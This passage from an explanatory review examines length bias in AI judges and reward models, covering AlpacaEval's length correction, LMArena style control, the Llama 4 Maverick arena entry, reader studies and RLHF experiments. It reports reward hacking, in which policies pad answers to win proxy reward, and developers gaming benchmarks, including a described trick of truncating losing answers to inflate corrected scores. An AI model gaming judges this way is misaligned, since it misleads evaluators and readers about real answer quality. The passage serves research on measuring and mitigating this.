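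Suppose a model has $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 1$, its answers are always one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, and instruction difficulty has no effect. Since $\tanh(-1)$ is about −0.76, the regression predicts a win rate of logistic(−1.26), or 22 percent. Removing the length term gives a corrected win rate of logistic(−0.5), or 38 percent.

After the length correction, the win rate of an older GPT-4 version, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent, and the model gained 20 places. Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral model, whose answers were about 28 percent longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent and lost eight places. Proprietary models mostly rose, and the largest losses were among open models trained with human-preference methods. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-model developers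 having exploited the benchmark's bias toward longer answers.

Removing the length term brought the AI judge's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. This suggests that the AI judge gave length more weight than the human voters did.

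The corrected score still varies with length. The baseline model's corrected win rate ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the prompts for concise and detailed answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a Llama 3 model trained to obey length instructions scored from 23 to 29 percent, depending on the length it was told to write.

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer down to a few characters except those that beat the baseline at about the same length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent and the corrected one was 25.9 percent. They then added a small penalty on $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length. This lowered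 the corrected win rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression. Each model gets a strength, and the probability that one model beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their strengths. In August 2024, *Does style matter?*, a post by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added four properties of the answers to this regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. To get the length term, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, then normalizes the result. Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33.

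Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization gives each property a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56 percent of otherwise even comparisons. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists was shared with length.

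Even this modest advantage changed many ranks, because the models were close together.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 18 |

The top-ranked model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first under every control. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped sharply, which makes sense if their style was better than their substance. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and positive tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, since newer models had become more emotionally expressive.

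### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

On April 5, 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced a family of open models and cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released a different version. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the tested model's name indicated that it was optimized for conversationality.

LMArena responded with a public statement, which Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced on his blog on April 8. It said that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected and should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies, added the released version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*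 (2025) described the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd, although neighboring models' scores often differed only marginally.

The case shows that developers can optimize a model for human votes as well as for an AI judge's score, and that the resulting model can be very different from the one people download. It is unclear how many of the extra votes came from length, because the two versions also differed in tone, formatting and probably much else, and nobody published votes on the same answers with only the length changed.

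### What a length coefficient can and cannot show

Both regressions show that longer answers win more often when the models' average strengths are held constant. Calling this a bias assumes that the extra text is worth nothing to the reader, which LMSYS did not claim. Its post says that length may go along with real quality, as when a step-by-step explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena repeated this caution in its later work on tone, which is also observational.

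Including model strengths in the regression doesn't remove this problem. They account for a model being better on average, so the length coefficient comes from comparisons in which a model wrote more than usual relative to its opponent. A chatbot that knows a lot about burns and little about tax law might write 400 tokens on burns and win, then write 150 on tax and lose. The regression would attribute the win to length, although the chatbot won because it knew more about burns.

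Some evidence suggests that longer answers win largely because they contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a study that split AI judges' verdicts into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains, and it attributed the success of longer answers mainly to the information. But information may not explain all of it. The same paper describes GPT-4 judges that preferred long answers even when they were wrong, and in the expansion pairs, some judges favored the longer answer even though the content was meant to be the same.

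The study of vision-language judges, which compare answers to questions about images, shows that a preference for informative answers can seem accurate until the data change. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 percent of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65 percent. When the researchers removed pairs until this share reached 50 percent, accuracy fell to slightly above random guessing. The judges were the same, but informativeness no longer predicted the correct answer.

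A length correction removes any real value of longer answers along with the rater's bias toward them. Let $t$ be the true value of another hundred tokens and $b$ the rater's bias toward them, both in the units of the regression. The length coefficient estimates $t + b$, and the correction removes the whole sum. The table compares two models that are equally good apart from length, one of which writes 200 more tokens per answer. The fair win rate includes the effect of $t$ but not of $b$.

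| $t$ | $b$ | Length coefficient | Fair win rate of the longer model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.15 | 0.25 | 55% | 62% | 50% |
| +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| −0.10 | +0.15 | 0.05 | 45% | 52% | 50% |
| −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The top two rows have the same coefficient, but the correction moves the win rate closer to the fair value in one and further from it in the other. When extra text has some real value, the correction helps only if more than half of the length effect is bias. In the bottom two rows the added text is harmful, and the correction is too weak. In the last row, the judge's bias exactly offsets the harm, so the coefficient is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the judge is fair.

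The AlpacaEval results do not settle which row is closest to reality. The length correction moved the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, and so toward human taste, but Arena voters also have a length coefficient. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise still lowered its win rate by 8 points after the correction, either because the correction left some bias in place or because the shorter answers were worse.

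$t$ also changes with answer length. In the earlier worked example, it was positive up to 300 tokens and negative beyond that. A regression with one length coefficient averages over both ranges, so a correction fitted to 200-token answers could be too strong for them and too weak for the same model's 800-token answers at the end of training. Separating $t$ from $b$ requires evidence of whether the extra text helps readers, which votes alone don't provide.

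## Whether readers are better served by longer, more detailed answers

To learn whether extra text helps readers, researchers have to measure whether readers get the right answer, understand more or decide better, and how long that takes. Few experiments vary length alone, and those that come closest mostly use answers shorter than 150 words.

### Confidence and accuracy

Longer answers make readers more confident in them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had three language models pick answers to exam or trivia questions and then explain them at different lengths. GPT-4o mini's long explanations had a median of 95 words and its short ones 24. A third version of about 9 words gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The model had already chosen its answer, so a longer explanation couldn't make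 it more correct. The 179 participants each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model was right.

Participants were more confident after long explanations than after short ones (a Bayes factor of 25, which is strong evidence), and more confident after short ones than after none. They did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant would rate a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement and no explanation. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they overrode the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right a third of the time, so they probably could not use the extra detail to check the answers.

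*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that the average length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much readers' confidence shifted. But length varied with the warmth and personalization that the researchers were manipulating, so they could not isolate the effect of length.

Some kinds of detail help readers notice errors by giving them a way to test the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with access to an AI answer. The AI answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less, and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation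 contradicted itself than when it had no explanation.

### Decisions and understanding

Explanations improved decisions in one experiment. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw only its prediction got 48.5 percent right, and those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5 percent. The second group accepted 89.2 percent of the model's correct answers and, when the model was wrong, still chose the right answer 47.5 percent of the time. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5 percent.

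The LSAT is a favorable case for explanations because each question contains what a reader needs to check the reasoning. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted either a stranger's income or whether a stranger would reoffend, and adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or reliance on the AI. Both experiments compare an explanation with no explanation, so neither measures whether a longer explanation helps more than a short one.

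Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, compared short, medium and long answers. They showed 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and asked whether the AI was correct. In seven of the questions, they had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. Participants caught an estimated 25 percent of the errors in short answers, 54 percent in medium ones and 31 percent in long ones. When the AI was right, participants agreed with it 71 to 81 percent of the time across the three lengths.

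This is weak evidence for a best length. Each question had only one answer, and the seven flawed answers average just over two per length group, so the apparent effect of length may come from a few easy or hard questions. The confidence intervals also overlap. The longest answer had 150 words, about the length of the burn answer at the start of training in the earlier example, so the experiment doesn't show how 600-word answers affect readers.

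Evidence on comprehension is even more limited. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 readers did better on a comprehension test after using interactive AI summaries than after reading longer summaries written by people. But they could ask the AI questions, and everyone read the human-written summaries first, so practice may explain some of the gain. A pilot for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) suggested that participants who could consult a long text while answering may have searched it for the answers instead of trying to understand it.

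A better experiment would give people the same task with short, medium or long answers and test what they remember. *HARP* (2026), which presents a platform for studying conversations with AI, describes an experiment like this that also varies how technical the language is, but data collection had not begun as of July 2026.

Long answers can also harm a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) grouped conversations with the same model and instruction into fifths by the length of the model's replies. On coding tasks, performance averaged 55.3 in the fifth with the shortest replies and 42.5 in the fifth with the longest. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which cause confusion later. The causation might also run the other way, if models write more once a conversation has gone wrong.

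### Precision and coverage

Researchers can measure the factual content of a long answer without any readers. They have a language model split the answer into short, self-contained claims, such as "hold the burn under cool water" and "do so for 20 minutes", and check each one against Wikipedia or search results. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, its precision is the share that is supported:

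$$\text{Precision} = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

Precision alone favors short answers, because an answer with one safe claim scores 100 percent. Recall measures coverage, but nobody can list every fact an ideal answer should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to choose a number $K$ of supported facts, up to which the reader is assumed to care about more. The two measures are then combined in their harmonic mean, F1@K:

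$$\text{Recall@}K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1\text{@}K = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall@}K}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall@}K}$$

Suppose a short answer to the burn question makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long answer makes 30, 21 of them supported.

| Answer | Precision | Recall@10 | F1@10 | Recall@20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (9 of 10 supported) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
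| Long (21 of 30 supported) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The long answer has higher coverage and lower precision at both settings, but it scores higher overall only if $K$ is 12 or more. Choosing $K$ therefore means judging how much detail the question needs, and a question about a minor burn may not need 20 facts. The measure also penalizes a wrong claim about putting butter on a burn the same as a wrong date. Padding that contains no claims, such as a cheerful closing line, doesn't affect the score at any length.

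Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured how factual precision changes when only the requested length varies. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Their automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 89 percent of facts. Precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

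These averages don't show how accurate the added text was. If the biographies had the same number of facts per word at every length, about 89.5 percent of the facts in the 400 additional words would be true, but the 500-word biography would still have nearly nine times as many errors as the 100-word one in five times the text. Whether the longer biography serves readers better depends on what they use it for.

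The same experiments help explain why added text gets worse. The best supported explanation is that the model runs out of the facts it can state most reliably. Two 400-word answers on one topic each (early life and career) had a precision of 86.0 percent, while answers that split the same number of words between the two topics had 88.3 percent. The experiments gave little support to two other explanations. Early errors did not appear to cause later ones, since the precision of the remaining sentences hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues put a false fact in the first sentence (91.2 percent, compared with 90.8 percent without it). Accuracy also did not appear to fall just because the model had already written more text, since a 200-word section on a person's career stayed at about 92.5 percent whether it followed 100 words or 400.

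This supports the earlier suggestion that a policy pads its answers because it runs out of useful things to add, although the researchers changed a fixed model's instructions and did no training. They also tested only GPT-4o, and a newer model that knows more could presumably write longer answers before it started padding.

Writing more doesn't guarantee much more coverage either. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replaced $K$ with a list of reference facts that a language model extracts from retrieved documents and ranks by importance. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, for an average of 7.4 reference facts per question. Gemini covered 44.4 percent of the reference facts and GPT-4o mini 42.6 percent, but their precision was 28.6 and 38.6 percent. The 20 or so additional claims therefore covered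 roughly one more reference fact in every seven or eight answers. (Precision is low partly because the checker counts a claim as unsupported if the retrieved documents don't mention it, and it found far more of those than contradictions.)

Both are small models from 2024 and 2025, and they differ in more than length. Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality.

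### Medical answers from current models

Results for newer models come mostly from medical benchmarks that grade answers against rubrics. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on 406 clinical scenarios, with instructions to give concise, default or detailed answers. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and Qwen's from about 800 to 2,500. Scores rose with length for both models, by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. That effect is sizable, since adjusting for length narrowed the gap between the top two systems on the benchmark's real-world scenarios from 0.073 to 0.038. The researchers note that the slope includes the effect of anything else the models changed when asked for detail.

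HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, charges for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula. For an answer with rubric score $s$ and length $\ell$ in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

The length adjustment subtracts one point, on a 100-point scale, for every 340 characters beyond 2,000. KMed-31B, a medical model, averages about 4,400 characters per answer and loses 7.1 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averages 3,100 and loses 3.2. The adjustment widens Sol's lead from about 12 points to 16.

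The length penalty is based on an assumption about what readers want, and other evidence suggests that very short answers also serve clinicians poorly. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system tested on this benchmark, reports rubric scores for 525 answers by length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. Beyond 5,000, the length penalty exceeded the gain in rubric score. The shortest answers scored worst because they left out items that the rubric required. The scores level off much as they would under diminishing returns, but each length group contains different questions, so the scores can't be used to estimate a feature–quality slope.

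Rubric scores like these mostly measure completeness. The 2,500-character answer might serve a doctor with four minutes between patients better than the 4,500-character one, even if the longer answer meets another criterion, but neither benchmark tested this.

### Questions that call for length and questions that don't

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* tests models on prompts that are best answered briefly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, wrote the least unnecessary text, ahead of GPT-5 and other much more capable models. More capable models evidently don't need to write more on such prompts.

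A reward model could take the question into account when it decides how much credit length deserves. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, call a query length-sensitive if people typically want a longer, more detailed answer, as with "Explain to me like I'm five". A length-neutral query calls for a direct answer, as when someone asks what makes garlic spicy. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), gives the reward model three outputs. One scores quality and is trained to be uncorrelated with length, one scores length, and one reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

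$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + w(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

They compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and two methods that suppress length everywhere. Bal balances the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Like ALBM, Odin learns separate quality and length scores, but discards the length score before reinforcement learning. They tested the methods on pairs of answers to open-domain questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project, labeled with human preferences.

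| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| Bal | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| Odin | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| ALBM | 63% | 30% | 47% |

Bal and Odin more than doubled errors on length-sensitive pairs. When people want a fuller answer, length is evidence of which answer is better, and a reward model that ignores length can't use that evidence.

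The size of this effect is partly an artifact of how Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs. They labeled a pair length-neutral if the human had preferred the shorter answer and length-sensitive otherwise, without classifying the questions themselves. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would therefore get almost every length-sensitive pair right and every length-neutral pair wrong. Any correction that weakens the preference for length will tend to lower accuracy on the length-sensitive pairs and raise it on the length-neutral ones, even if the questions in the two sets are similar.

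Overall accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it still supports keeping some credit for length, since both suppression methods were less accurate than the ordinary reward model. ALBM's advantage is less clear. In the paper's five comparisons, which cover three datasets and three base models, ALBM was always more accurate than both suppression methods but was more accurate than the ordinary reward model in only two.

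Bu and colleagues also trained policies against each reward model. Answers averaged 198 tokens from the SFT model, 261 from the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, 125 from Bal's policy, 206 from Odin's and 228 from ALBM's. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the ordinary policy. On length-sensitive prompts, Bal's policy won 20 percent of comparisons and lost 56 percent, while ALBM's won 40 percent and lost 30 percent. On length-neutral prompts, ALBM's won 34 percent and lost 26 percent. So a policy can write somewhat less and still do better, but the one that wrote about half as much did worse. However, the judge was another AI model, and no reader used any of the answers.

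A separate test suggests that people's preference for longer answers varies by subject. On questions from Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and law, human ratings correlated with length more strongly in some forums than in others. ALBM's reliance on length followed this pattern more closely than the ordinary model's or Odin's did. The test used ratings, so it doesn't show whether longer answers helped readers more.

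### Which kind of detail makes an answer better

Whether a longer answer is better depends on its purpose. If it should cover everything important, relevant detail makes it better, and the medical rubrics support this up to a few thousand characters. If it should help readers avoid mistakes, it needs detail they can check, such as the LSAT explanations and the clickable sources. In these experiments, the only clear benefit of length without relevant or checkable detail was to raise readers' confidence, which is harmful when the answer is wrong.

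The decoupling point also depends on this choice. The precision of GPT-4o's biographies was already falling between 100 and 200 words, while rubric scores for the medical answers were still rising at 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words. A gold judge that rewards completeness will therefore place the decoupling point later in a run than one that counts errors, even if both judge the same checkpoints accurately.

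## How much of the measured gain from RLHF is length

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy judge is a reward model trained on people's preferences. RLHF raises models' scores and makes their answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had largely dismissed the added length as an artifact of the training algorithm, and asked how much of the gain would remain without the added length.

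They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings, each with its own reward model.

| Setting | Prompts | Source of the preferences | SFT length (tokens) | Length after PPO (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | General questions | Human labelers | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | Technical questions from StackExchange | Upvotes | 203 | 257 |
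| RLCD | Conversations | A model, prompted to write one helpful and one unhelpful answer | 59 | 94 |

They measured the gain without human raters, using the reward model's own score and a simulated preference test. In the test, 12 "annotators" built from OpenAI models chose between two policies' answers to 500 held-out prompts.

### Reward gain at equal length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket:

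$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in bucket $b$, and $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in that bucket. Dividing NRG by the total reward gain gives the share of the gain that length doesn't explain.

Suppose the SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1.0. After training, the policy writes 20 short answers that average 0.1 and 80 long ones that average 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7, but the average for each length rises by only 0.1. The shift toward long answers therefore explains all but about 14 percent of the gain.

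| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Same share, stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

Stack's share is probably higher because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to earn reward by writing more.

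The 2.0 percent figure for WebGPT is fragile. Answers averaged 100 tokens before training and 230 after, so few length buckets contain many answers from both models, and the comparison rests on unusually long SFT answers and unusually short trained ones. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The share rose to 15.1 percent, though the total gain was only 0.20.

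Even with more overlap, a bucket still mixes answers to different prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty can distort the comparison. The rewrites in the rent-seeking paper's 2026 runs avoid this problem.

Like the regressions on votes, the buckets also attribute to length the effect of any useful information that comes with it. NRG is measured in the proxy judge's units, so a low share shows how the policy earned its reward but not whether its answers improved.

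### Training on length alone

To find out whether the reward model contributed anything beyond length, Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at 1 when the answer has the target length $L$, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a 100-token answer earns 0.64. The target keeps the policy from producing ever longer answers. They kept the usual KL penalty, and also tried the formula without it. As a baseline without RL training, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

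The table gives each method's simulated win rate against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in parentheses.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

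The length-only reward did about as well as the reward model in all three settings. With 500 prompts, chance typically moves a win rate by about 2 points, so the differences between the top two rows mean little. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models of the time did not convincingly outperform a simple heuristic.

The other rows show that the gain from RLHF was not only length. On WebGPT, length-only training added 18 tokens to the average answer and won 56 percent of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers added 41 tokens and won 48 percent. On RLCD, the length-only policy's answers were also shorter than the longest-of-eight answers, and its win rate was 12 points higher. Stack was the only setting where picking the longest answer did nearly as well as training.

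Length-only training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition is the easiest way to write more, but the SFT model rarely produces repetitive text, so the penalty discourages it. The policy then has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Consistent with this explanation, runs without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD produced longer answers that won less often. But nobody checked directly whether the penalized policy's answers contained more information.

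The simulated raters, which ran on GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, are another weak point. Singhal and colleagues warn that such raters may favor length themselves. They didn't simply pick the longer answer, since the longest-of-eight answers failed on two settings. But a moderate preference for length could still inflate both the 58 and the 56 percent, and the study didn't correct for it as AlpacaEval later did.

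### Where the preference for length came from

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from getting longer by changing the reinforcement learning. They strengthened the KL penalty, penalized length, dropped long answers from the updates, or rescaled the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation. Dropping long answers or penalizing length often kept the reward from improving at all. Where training worked, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO.

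Some of the text that RLHF added had no detectable effect on the simulated raters' preferences. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, yet the policy still won 49 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. About 100 of the 130 tokens that ordinary PPO had added therefore made no detectable difference to the raters. On RLCD, the same change shortened answers from 94 tokens to 82, but the policy won only 41 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

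These results pointed to the reward models. In the preference data, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7 percent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 percent of Stack pairs and 63.1 percent of RLCD pairs. The reward models amplified this mild imbalance. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set. They also retrained the reward models on modified data. One method, balancing, discards pairs until the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. Another, random pairing, adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred over an answer to a different prompt.

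| Reward model | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced data | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's correlation with length, but the model's accuracy fell almost to the 50 percent expected by chance. The model seems to have learned little besides length, although balancing also left it with less data to learn from. Random pairing roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that a reward model can rely less on length without becoming less accurate.

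The reward models' behavior during training helps explain this. Over five passes through the data, the score difference stayed near zero for most pairs, which means the model never learned to tell those answers apart. On the few pairs where it was confident, its choice mostly followed length, even when that choice was wrong. Length was easier to learn from this data than other patterns. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

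The best evidence that RLHF gains don't come entirely from length is in the same study. On Stack, the policy trained with balanced data averaged 148 tokens per answer, compared with 203 for the SFT model and 257 for ordinary PPO, yet it beat ordinary PPO in 57 percent of comparisons. If the simulated raters favored length, it won despite that bias. The result did not carry over to RLCD, where the balanced policy won only 44 percent of comparisons.

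Reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers by itself. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and the policy's answers did not get longer. Refusals are short and often harmless. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, lengthened WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 164.

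### A length control with human raters

Three years earlier, OpenAI had measured the effect of length with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and found that it accounted for a smaller share of the gain. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens.

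"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" found that its policies learned to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, differences in length explained about a third of the gap in human preference between the policy trained with feedback and the supervised model. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones by about 5 percent, to about 65 percent.

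This is a share of human preference, not of the reward model's score, so it isn't directly comparable with NRG. The setting also favored a low figure, because the summaries couldn't get much longer and Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely enough to reach 77 percent agreement with the researchers. Length can matter much more for a chatbot with no natural length limit and a reward model that agrees with human labelers 61.5 percent of the time.

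### Reward models that leave length out

If longer answers accounted for the whole gain, a reward model that gives no credit for length should produce a policy no better than the SFT model. Several groups have built such reward models.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used product-of-experts, training a large model and a small one together to predict human preferences. The small model learned faster and received input with random noise added. It was meant to pick up crude patterns such as length, leaving the large model to learn the rest. They then discarded the small model and trained the policy against the large one. Starting from a version of Llama fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions, ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34 percent on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, compared with 14 percent for the new method. Human annotators gave the new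 method's answers a win rate of 57.5 percent against ordinary PPO's, counting ties as half.

The annotators also compared the new policy with the SFT model, and its win rate was only 54.2 percent. It did better against the ordinary PPO policy, which hints that ordinary PPO had made the SFT model worse. Shen and colleagues didn't report a direct comparison between the ordinary policy and the SFT model, and they used only a limited number of human ratings. They also trained a policy against the small model alone. That policy's answers were as long as those from ordinary PPO, but a separate reward model scored them below the SFT model's.

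The separation between the two models was far from complete. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

*ODIN* (2024), the method described earlier that discards its length score before reinforcement learning, separates length more directly. The sum of its quality score $r_Q$ and length score $r_L$ learns to predict the human preference, and the reward model also minimizes

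$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with answer length $L$ within a batch. This pushes the quality score toward zero correlation with length and the length score toward perfect correlation.

*ODIN* avoids much of the trouble with length buckets by training many policies with different settings, plotting each one's win score against its average length, and comparing the best policies at each length. A stronger KL penalty limited length, but it also pulled the win score back toward the SFT model's. Policies trained with *ODIN*'s reward model scored higher than those trained with an ordinary one, even when the ordinary one was combined with length penalties, clipped rewards and more tuning. Because the compared answers are about equally long, length can't explain this difference. An AI judge assigned the scores, though, so other features it favors could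 still have contributed.

Some later methods correct for length less bluntly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve, not a straight line, to the relation between length and reward, which matters if extra text helps only up to a point. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularization term to the reward model and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. However, *One Bias After Another* found signs of overcorrection in reward models that their developers had trained to have no length bias.

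### What 2026 training runs show

Singhal and colleagues studied small models from 2023, whose reward models were only slightly better than chance on some data. Two studies from 2026 have since measured the same trade-off on current pipelines, and both suggest that most of the gain remains without the added length.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the versions of Qwen3 that answer without hidden reasoning, so the token counts cover only what a user would see. In one run they used ordinary GRPO. In the other they multiplied each answer's reward by

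$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

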